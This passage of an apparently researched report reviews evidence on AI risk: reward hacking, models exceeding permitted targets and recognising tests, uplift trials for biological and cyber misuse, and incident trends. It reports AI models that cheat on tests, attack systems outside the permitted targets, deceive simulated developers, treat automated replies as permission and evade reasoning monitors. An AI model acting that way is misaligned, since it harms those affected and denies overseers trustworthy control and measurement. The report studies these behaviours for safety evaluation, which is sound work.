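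The researchers had more success when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It cheated as much as before, but the spread to other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This fits the results on insecure code, because in both cases an innocent explanation for the narrow behaviour prevented most or all of the wider harm. Instructions during training seem to affect what a model learns from its conduct, whereas a reminder to a finished agent comes after that learning has happened.

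The artificial steps limit what the experiment shows about commercial models. Without the documents about cheating, the model might have discovered the exploits much later or not at all, and developers try to remove tasks that allow such exploits. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* supports the general concern, since it advises developers to keep the share of flawed training examples as low as possible to limit deception. It also reports, more reassuringly, that agents interacting with one another on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not appear to become less safe.

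The spread of misbehaviour beyond the original cheating matters more for the risk profile than the cheating itself. Reward hacking is an old fault that makes a product worse at its job. If it can also lead to sabotage, a developer has to treat a cheated coding test as a possible sign of hazards unrelated to coding.

### Attacks outside the permitted targets

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more likely than the company's previous models to carry out unauthorised attacks. The institute gave the models a security test in a simulation and specified which systems they could attack. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on outside software that other programs depend on in 29.2 per cent of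 runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra also deceived simulated software developers in the process.

These rates combine inclination and ability:

Completed attacks = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

AISI's completion rates alone cannot show how much of the difference between Sol and Astra came from skill and how much from inclination to attack. If both models had attempted an attack in 32 per cent of runs, and Sol had succeeded in one in five attempts and Astra in nine in ten, the results would have been almost the same as those AISI found. Astra is certainly the better attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that it broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in a range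 of unauthorised activity more often, which suggests that inclination rose as well. A developer needs to know how much each contributed to decide whether to change the model's conduct or restrict its access.

Some of the attacks may have come from confusion about the rules. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, Astra completed attacks on simulated internet targets only occasionally. It also often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written the reply. Astra was therefore better than the older models at recognising that it needed permission, but worse at staying within limits without it.

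AISI ran these tests with OpenAI's protective filters switched off. That is the right way to study a model's inclinations, which filters would hide, but it makes 29.2 per cent a poor estimate of how often customers would see such an attack, because OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour. The figure is most useful for judging how much preventing these attacks depends on those safeguards, which is more than it did for the previous two models.

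### Errors without a consistent aim

The results so far might suggest that stronger models pursue the wrong goals with greater skill. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found something different. They asked whether models fail because they consistently aim at the wrong thing or because their behaviour is erratic. To find out, they typically ran a model on the same question at least 30 times and split its errors in two:

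Error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely the answers scatter. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance, so its incoherence is 1.

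Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and Alibaba's Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors became. Harder questions call for more reasoning, which might have explained the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but noticeably more incoherent.

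Model size had mixed effects. Errors by larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and slightly less coherent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues separately trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical curve. As these models grew, bias shrank faster than variance, so they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

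If failures of advanced AI are mostly erratic, they will look like industrial accidents, and the familiar remedy of averaging the answers from several attempts will apply. Using ten attempts cuts the variance to a tenth. Averaging does not reduce bias, because all ten attempts would share the same wrong aim. It is also impractical for many agents, because actions such as deleting a file cannot be averaged.

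Incoherence is the share of a model's error due to variance rather than bias, so it can rise even when both parts of the error fall. If a stronger model cuts the error from 40 to 10 while incoherence rises from 50 to 80 per cent, the part due to variance falls from 20 to 8 and the part due to bias from 20 to 2. The stronger model would be more consistent and less biased, even though its remaining mistakes were more erratic.

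The tasks also limit how far the result contradicts the work on reward hacking. Hägele and colleagues believe that the goals they measured were close to the intended ones, so models had little to exploit. Where the measured goal is flawed, they worry that the flaw will account for most of the error as models improve and other mistakes disappear. Pan and colleagues found much the same in their traffic simulations. Hägele and colleagues' study is a good reason to doubt that stronger models will develop stable goals of their own, but it is not evidence that they will stop exploiting the goals developers give them. It also used models from 2025, which are much weaker than Astra.

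### Newer models that behave better

Some evidence points towards better behaviour. OpenAI's launch announcement portrayed Astra as far better behaved. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* objects that the announcement left out contradictory independent findings, although OpenAI described Astra's simulated attacks in the accompanying safety report.

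OpenAI's description and AISI's findings could both be accurate. A model can improve in ordinary work and still become more dangerous in rare situations. It would then have fewer faults in total, but the largest plausible loss would be greater. Anyone who only counted faults would see this change in the risk profile as progress.

There are clearer signs of improvement in Anthropic's models. The company trains its recent models on a document that sets out how they should behave. Claude Sonnet 4, which did not have this training, broke the document's rules in about 15 per cent of tests, and the later Sonnet 4.6 did so in about 2 per cent. Greater ability does not seem to be the main reason, because OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a capable model that was never trained on the document, also broke the rules in 15 per cent of tests. This comparison suggests that the gain came from training, although one company's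 model can't be expected to follow another company's rules.

Training can also make behaviour worse. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it showed more deception than earlier models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The company still plans to build later models on the same base model with different reinforcement learning, so it evidently blames the later stages of training.

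Pan and colleagues changed a program's capability and kept its reward the same, while MacDiarmid and colleagues changed the training and compared versions of one model. Commercial models are the most realistic ones tested, but comparisons between them show less about cause than the other experiments do because they can't separate these influences. Sol and Astra differ in ability, training tasks and safety training all at once, and OpenAI does not publish enough detail for outsiders to work out which difference mattered.

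### Models that recognise a test

The oversight argument casts doubt on all of these measurements if models can recognise a test, and there is now direct evidence that leading models sometimes do. METR observed that Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test it was taking. AISI said the main limitation of its results on Astra was the model's awareness of the simulation. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of OpenAI's safety report, notes that the company reported more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

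Changes in how often models recognise tests can create a large false trend in measured misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the tests it mistakes for real work and in none of those it recognises. If it recognises a fifth of its tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 8 per cent of all tests. If its successor recognises three-fifths, they will see it in 4 per cent. Misbehaviour appears to have halved, even though the two models behave identically in real use.

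Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI updated it to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. The update said readers should weigh that absence alongside the findings on test recognition.

A model that recognises a simulation might also behave worse than it would in the real world, because it could reason that an attack will hurt nobody, as a player does in a video game. AISI's figure of 29.2 per cent could therefore overstate or understate how inclined Astra is to behave this way in the real world. After reading the transcripts and considering earlier incidents, the institute concluded only that similar behaviour outside a simulation was possible.

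METR finds it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly. It argues that if OpenAI's monitoring caught cheating and attempts to conceal it, the monitoring would probably also catch more worrying tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. This is reasonable if a model is careless in everything it does, but less convincing if it is careless about small violations and careful about large ones. METR adds that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

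METR says outsiders need evidence about how a developer trains and monitors its models, because no test of a finished model can distinguish good conduct from good concealment. Without that evidence, METR's concern might seem impossible to test, since it would worry however the next model behaved. METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review its report. It says the review did not change its conclusions, but also that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

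Reading a model's written reasoning has been one of the best ways to find out what is behind its behaviour, and METR praises OpenAI for not training models to make that reasoning look innocent. But the method may be becoming less useful. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. He thinks it safe to assume that future models in the series will always know when they are being tested, unless OpenAI changes course. The evidence shows that models are recognising more tests, but not that they recognise every test. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of conduct, but its scores are weaker evidence of good behaviour because it recognises more tests.

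AISI has had some success designing tests from records of earlier incidents, and it thinks testers could do this on a much larger scale. These tests target known faults. AISI calls detecting kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question".

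## Trials of how much AI adds to biological and cyber misuse

A model that follows instructions can still be dangerous, because the people instructing it may want to cause harm. How much danger it adds depends on what those people could have done without it. Researchers estimate the added danger with uplift trials, whose design comes from medicine.

They recruit volunteers and assign each one at random to work with AI or with ordinary tools such as a search engine. Everyone attempts the same task, which needs an end point that someone can check, ideally without knowing who had AI. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in skill and motivation, so a difference too large to blame on chance probably comes from the AI. The simplest measure is

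Uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

The difference in success rates between the group with AI and the comparison group is an estimate of marginal risk for the task tested, because the comparison group has the tools an attacker could use anyway. Many researchers instead report the ratio of the two rates, which can mislead. A rise from 1 to 3 per cent and a rise from 30 to 90 per cent are both threefold, but the second adds 30 times as many successes.

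*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the same gain in ability can be good or bad, depending on who benefits and what they want to do. Because the volunteers mean no harm, a trial can show what people could do with AI, but not how many would try to do harm with it.

### From written plans to laboratory work

The best-known early studies, in 2024, tested only planning. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to answer questions about creating a biological threat, some with GPT-4 and some with only the internet. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. At RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest compared attack plans that people drew up with and without a model. Neither study found a statistically significant difference. RAND's participants used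 public models and struggled with refusals, whereas OpenAI supplied a research version with fewer safeguards. Both results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models were far weaker than today's and producing a pathogen takes much more than a plan.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the question in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, eight weeks to work through tasks that model the recreation of a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Participants got safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. Half had only the internet, while the rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched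 off.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so, and five of the 76 without.

| Measure | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, rate the organisers assumed in advance | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks, rate outside forecasters expected | 27% | 12% |
| Core tasks, actual rate | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
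| Growing cells, participants who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Of the three actual differences, only the last was statistically significant. Far fewer people finished than the organisers had planned for, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so on the core tasks alone the models might have cut success to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

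Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the estimated probability of some benefit was about 86 per cent. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, which is a reason for caution. However, the group with access to AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

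A 1.4-fold effect would turn every five successes into seven. The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but the models may still have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to models lost confidence in them, while those without access became more convinced that they were missing something.

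Even a large uplift in the laboratory does not necessarily raise the risk of an attack by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. A doubling would still be serious, since such an outbreak could kill millions.

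### Larger gains at the keyboard

Trials that need no laboratory have found bigger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices difficult questions and programming problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets of tasks, and outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert results.

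Novices averaged over 17 per cent accuracy with models and about 5 per cent without them, a ratio of roughly three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The study was small and only partly randomised. Ten people without scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI, and 47 people with technical backgrounds each worked under one condition.

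On many tasks, the models scored higher alone than when novices used them. The trial therefore partly measured the models' knowledge, minus whatever the novices lost by asking poor questions or ignoring good answers. The two groups did about equally well on one set of tasks, for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search the literature, where a model might have helped. However, some models refused to answer and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions, which may also have affected the result. If Zhang and colleagues are right, AI adds less when people already have the important information.

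AISI found a similarly large effect on written work. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. AISI also reported that novices had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. Their success does not by itself show that AI improved their chances, since five of Hong and colleagues' participants completed the core tasks without AI.

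The laboratory and computer trials used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Differences in model quality are therefore unlikely to explain why one trial found a large effect and the other did not. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, takes the contrast to mean that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

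### What an old null result says about new models

One explanation for the laboratory result is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by doing a job and can't easily get from text. If so, better models might not help much. The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

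Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' notebooks and conversations to see which explanation fitted. They concentrated on one of the core tasks, which began with choosing the right materials from a list. People could do this step entirely on a computer, so a model should have helped. Of the 60 people with models who reached this step, the original analysis counted 56 as choosing correctly. But many had ordered several items, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 completed the task.

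Success at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 12 in 29 (41 per cent), rather than the 12 in 56 (21 per cent) implied by the original count. If better advice had brought 90 per cent of the 60 to the hands-on stage with a workable plan, and 41 per cent of those had succeeded, overall success would have risen from 20 to 37 per cent without any improvement in hands-on skill. The true gain would probably be smaller, because people who chose well with poor advice may also have been better at laboratory work.

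Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and respond better to badly worded questions. But *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) found that the new models often fail to design complete laboratory procedures of a common and mostly harmless kind. The best of them, GPT-6 Astra, produced a sound procedure in 27 per cent of attempts and solved only 36 of 50 tasks when given ten attempts at each. Most failures came from leaving out checks that an experienced biologist makes routinely, rather than from errors about individual operations, and novices are the least likely to notice these omissions.

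Null results like these go out of date faster than positive ones. A newer model might help people where an older one did not, but if the older one did help, the newer one will usually help at least as much unless its developer has restricted it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case for the most advanced systems. Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with models from 2026, so the best laboratory evidence comes from systems more than a year old.

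Trials are slow, and it is getting harder to find volunteers who are used to working without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the need for such volunteers by randomly assigning people to an older or a newer model. The task, making a program for training AI run faster, was unrelated to misuse. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A biology trial could copy the design, but each result would understate the total gain over several models, because the older model used for comparison would also change over time.

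### Why developers raised their safeguards anyway

In 2025, before the results of the laboratory trial were published, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions against biological misuse. They said they could no longer rule out that their models could help a beginner make a weapon, though they did not claim to have shown this. One reason was that models had begun to outscore specialists on tests of laboratory knowledge. It was unclear what those scores meant for a beginner working in a laboratory, as one of the trial's authors explains in a post for METR (2026).

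Anthropic uses CB-1 for models that could help people make existing chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 for models that could help with new ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and the company keeps the expanded biological safeguards it had applied to earlier models. Anthropic argues that the model falls short of CB-2 because its weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce human experts.

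Part of the evidence for that judgement comes from exercises with expert teams. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Most participants said they could not have done the work without the model in the 16 hours allowed. But no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was a poor judge of which ideas were new and which details mattered. The time savings are also opinions rather than measured differences between groups with and without the model. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have crossed that threshold. Without knowing this, outsiders cannot tell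 whether the company set the threshold before or after it saw the scores.

These exercises matter because novices may not be the people to worry about most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts from neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists would mainly work faster and get help with troubleshooting. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. No large randomised trial has measured how much AI helps experts in the laboratory.

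Filters that block dangerous questions about viruses also block legitimate questions from medical researchers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85 per cent, because so many were harmless, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Blocking some harmless requests because "we cannot rule it out" is reasonable if the possible harm is a pandemic. The same policy would be hard to defend for every harm that nobody can rule out.

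In Zhang and colleagues' study, nearly 90 per cent of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. That finding largely predates the stricter filters, since only 11 per cent of the participants used Claude Opus 4, the only model in the study that Anthropic had released with its expanded protections.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The best evidence on cyberattacks comes from tests in which a model attacks a target on its own. AISI built a simulated company network in which an intruder must complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished the attack. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and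 finished in 3 of its 10 attempts, the first model to do so. The average number of steps rose by less than half, but the number of complete attacks went from none to three, which is roughly what one would expect when a long task succeeds only if every step does.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested later, finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three for the earlier version. With so few attempts, this is weak evidence of improvement, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much more than a third of the time by chance. Better evidence is that the newer version also completed, in 3 of 10 attempts, a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. Both versions had the same name, so a safety assessment of a named model can be out of date before the next named model appears.

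Neither network had anyone defending it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly protected organisations once it had access to their networks, but that nobody yet knew how it would perform against good defences. GPT-6 Astra's later success against AISI's hardened simulation partly answers that question, though a simulation still has no real security team looking for intruders.

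AISI also estimates leading models' time horizon for cyber tasks, as METR does for programming, but uses an 80 per cent success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, which is a 2.8-fold increase per year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or a 5.9-fold increase per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI does not know whether this reflects a faster trend or a one-off jump.

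The 4.7-month figure does not depend much on any single model, since leaving one out moves it only to between 4.1 and 5 months. It is weakest on the hardest tasks. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so they cannot show where its limit lies. AISI also timed human experts on little more than a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. The test limited how much text the models could process per task, which understates what they can do.

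In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, and gave only a small group of testers access to its full cyber abilities. Like Anthropic's CB-1, the designation is a company's judgement about capability. It justifies stronger controls but does not measure how much an attacker gains over existing tools.

AI has also helped defenders. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 known software flaws in Anthropic's own test. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that the model found roughly twice as many bugs as its predecessor, even though each earlier round of repairs had left fewer and subtler bugs. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this pattern when defenders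 have money, skill and early access.

### How long restrictions last

OpenAI and Anthropic can restrict their most capable models because those models run on computers they control. Nobody has that control over open-weight models, so the value of restricting a leading model depends partly on how soon an open-weight one matches its capabilities.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that open models lag by a few months at most. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to 12 months. His figure is also a rough guide to the lag of open models, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest ones. But it describes general ability rather than hacking skill, and Anthropic competes with those companies.

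If the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, a model six months behind the leader would manage tasks about two-fifths as long as the leader can, and a model 12 months behind would manage tasks about one-sixth as long. By Amodei's estimate, an open model would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, between October 2026 and April 2027.

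### Why the evidence is stronger for cyberattacks

AISI's simulations are not uplift trials, because they have no comparison group of people working without AI. Still, a model that finishes the attack alone needs only someone to direct it, so its success rate is close to the uplift for a person who could never have broken into a network. AI lets professional intruders work faster and at larger scale, but the simulations do not measure those gains. The evidence of change is therefore strongest for unskilled attackers and poorly protected targets.

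In biology, a model gives advice and a person has to carry it out. Mistakes also take longer to discover. A program that tries to break into a computer gets a result within seconds and can try something else, whereas a novice may wait days to discover that a culture has died, and still not know why. A hacker can find out which attempt works by trying each one on the target. Repeated attempts also helped GPT-6 Astra in *BenchBench-Cloning*, but in biology they are useful in practice only to someone who can tell the sound procedure from the faulty ones.

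In some ways, these obstacles would be greater for an attacker than they were in the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues provided the building, equipment and supplies, all of which an attacker would have to get without attracting attention. They also tested the tasks separately, so even the people who succeeded had not shown that they could run a whole project by themselves. Because an attacker would still need to obtain supplies, screening orders, as Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, could help for now.

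Machines may take over some of the physical work. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, describes how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory. The model designed more than 36,000 experiments, the robots ran them, and after six rounds the cost of making a test protein had fallen to 40 per cent below the previous best. People chose the goal, set the limits and improved some of the ingredients. The task was also unusually well suited to automation because it involved adjusting a recipe and measuring the result thousands of times. But nobody needed manual skill to carry out the experiments, and a novice with access to such a laboratory would not need it either. Companies that rent out automated laboratories would then have to screen their customers' experiments as carefully as suppliers screen orders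 for genetic material.

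## Trends in capability, use and recorded harm

Trials and simulations measure what people could do with AI under controlled conditions. Whether the risk has changed outside the laboratory depends on how capable AI systems have become, how widely people use them and how much harm results. Researchers track all three, but some much more accurately than others.

| Measure | Earlier value | Recent value | Increase |
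|---|---|---|---|
| Length of software task that a leading model completes half the time | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, 2023) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, 2026) | At least 270-fold |
| ChatGPT's weekly users | About 100 million (late 2023) | About 850 million (December 2025) | About eightfold |
| Incidents in the AI Incident Database | 149 (2023) | 362 (2025) | 2.4-fold |

Recorded harm grew more slowly than use, and use more slowly than capability. The three measures have different units, and only capability is measured in a controlled test, so these trends do not show that AI has become safer as it has improved.

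### Longer tasks

The figures for capability are METR's time horizons. To estimate them, METR fits a curve to agents' successes and failures on its software tasks. The curve has roughly this form:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. Both t and h are measured in a person's working time, and the model may finish much sooner.

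A model can fail at tasks shorter than its horizon and complete some that are longer. Based on METR's 2025 results, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 80 per cent of tasks that take a person about three hours. If the same relationship between task length and success holds for much longer tasks, it would also complete 20 per cent of those that take a person 80 hours. That success rate might be too low for an employer but still useful to an attacker who can keep trying.

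Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026, the horizon doubled about eight times, or once every four and a half months on average. The true pace may have been faster, because the figure for Mythos Preview is a lower limit. Few of METR's tasks are long enough to challenge the best models, so the estimates for those models depend on a handful of tasks. The estimates also depend on how METR treats cheating, as those for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. All the tasks involve software, so a model that can do a day's programming may still be little help with a day's laboratory work.

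Both sides of the debate expect capabilities to keep rising and disagree only about the consequences, so longer task horizons don't settle which side is right. The trend does give some support to the claim that change is gradual, because forecasters who extended METR's curve would have roughly anticipated what agents can now do, at least in programming.

### Wider use

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. It estimates that weekly users of all AI chatbots in the United States rose from 34 million to 243 million over the same two years. According to the trade publication ComplexDiscovery, Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that generative AI reached 53 per cent of the population within three years and that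 88 per cent of surveyed firms used AI.

Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors, so this looks fast for a normal technology. But neither figure measures how much people rely on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that people can try a chatbot in minutes but companies need years to reorganise around one.

Their thesis fits health advice less well. They expect safety concerns to slow adoption where mistakes can cause serious harm, and hospitals have indeed been cautious, but that caution does not protect patients who get the same service elsewhere. In a survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite, 32 per cent of American adults had used a chatbot for health information by December 2025, twice as many as in 2024. About 72 per cent of those people had used ChatGPT, and only 15 per cent had used a product from a healthcare provider. In another survey, 35 per cent of adults under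 50 used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support, although US regulators had not approved any chatbot to treat a mental disorder.

User counts are a poor measure of people's exposure to risks from agents. A programmer who asks a chatbot ten questions a day might switch to an agent that takes 500 actions a day with access to her company's files. She would still be one weekly user, but the number of daily actions that could destroy data would rise from zero to as many as 500. Whether this kind of exposure is growing depends on what permissions people give their agents and how often they check the work. If most agents can only read files or must ask before acting, that supports the normal-technology view, which predicts that people will limit the power of capable systems. If people grant broad permissions as soon as agents seem reliable, exposure to the newer hazards could grow much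 faster than the number of users.

### How an incident enters the record

The figures for harm are less reliable than those for capability and use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Reuel, 2025) reported that the 2024 total was 56.4 per cent higher than the previous year's, which is consistent with the 149 incidents that *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) lists for 2023. The annual total stayed below 100 until 2022.

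All these counts come from the AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger monitor, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has a tracker that classifies incidents and rates their severity.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system | Events in which AI led to harm, with a separate list of events that plausibly could | Incidents involving AI, algorithms or automated systems |
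| Method | Contributors submit reports and human editors review them | Software finds and sorts news articles in many languages | Each incident receives a category and severity ratings |
| Size in mid-2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 possible ones | 1,498 incidents |
| Weakness | Favours prominent events in English-language media | Contains duplicates and general articles | Often has too little information to rate severity |

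The MIT tracker draws on the AI Incident Database, so it does not independently confirm the first column. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites the tracker's count of 5,499 reports in that database as of March 2026, which editors had grouped into 1,366 incidents. An event therefore counts as one incident, however many articles cover it.

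The OECD's software has more trouble avoiding duplicates because it groups articles about an event only if they appear within four days of each other. A death and the lawsuit that follows it may therefore become two entries. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm, and found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The monitor's monthly total peaked at 435 entries in January 2026, but some of those will have been duplicates.

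Human editors avoid most duplicates but depend on what people send them. Of the 5,866 submissions the AI Incident Database had received, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors submit articles they happen to read. The count could rise or fall noticeably if a few of them became more or less active.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and report it, and the report has to reach the database and fit its definition. If 70 per cent of cases passed each filter, about 12 per cent of harms would enter the database. If that share rose to 81 per cent at each filter, about 28 per cent would enter, or 2.4 times as many. Modest improvements at every filter could therefore produce the whole increase in entries from 2023 to 2025 without any increase in harm. Reuel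 thought that wider use of AI and greater public awareness had both probably contributed to the rise in 2024.

The filters also make some harms more likely to be recorded than others. A shocking answer from an American chatbot can go viral within hours, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never make the news, because no single victim can see the pattern. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis concerns this kind of slow, widespread damage, so the databases are worst at recording the harms that would test it.

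Reporting laws will not soon produce a complete public record of AI incidents. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving some systems, but no authority has to combine or publish the reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, cover only a few leading developers and the most serious incidents, and neither requires those incidents to be disclosed publicly.

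In a survey of companies by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, which does not depend on press coverage, 8 per cent of organisations reported an AI incident in both 2024 and 2025. Among those with incidents, the share that had three to five rose from 30 to 50 per cent, while the share with one or two fell from 42 to 29 per cent. The remainder, which may include the companies with the most incidents, fell from 28 to 21 per cent, so it is hard to tell whether the average number rose. Low reporting may also reflect a lack of monitoring. Williams and Scurrell cite a finding that fewer than half of organisations, and only 9 per cent of small firms, monitor the AI systems they use.

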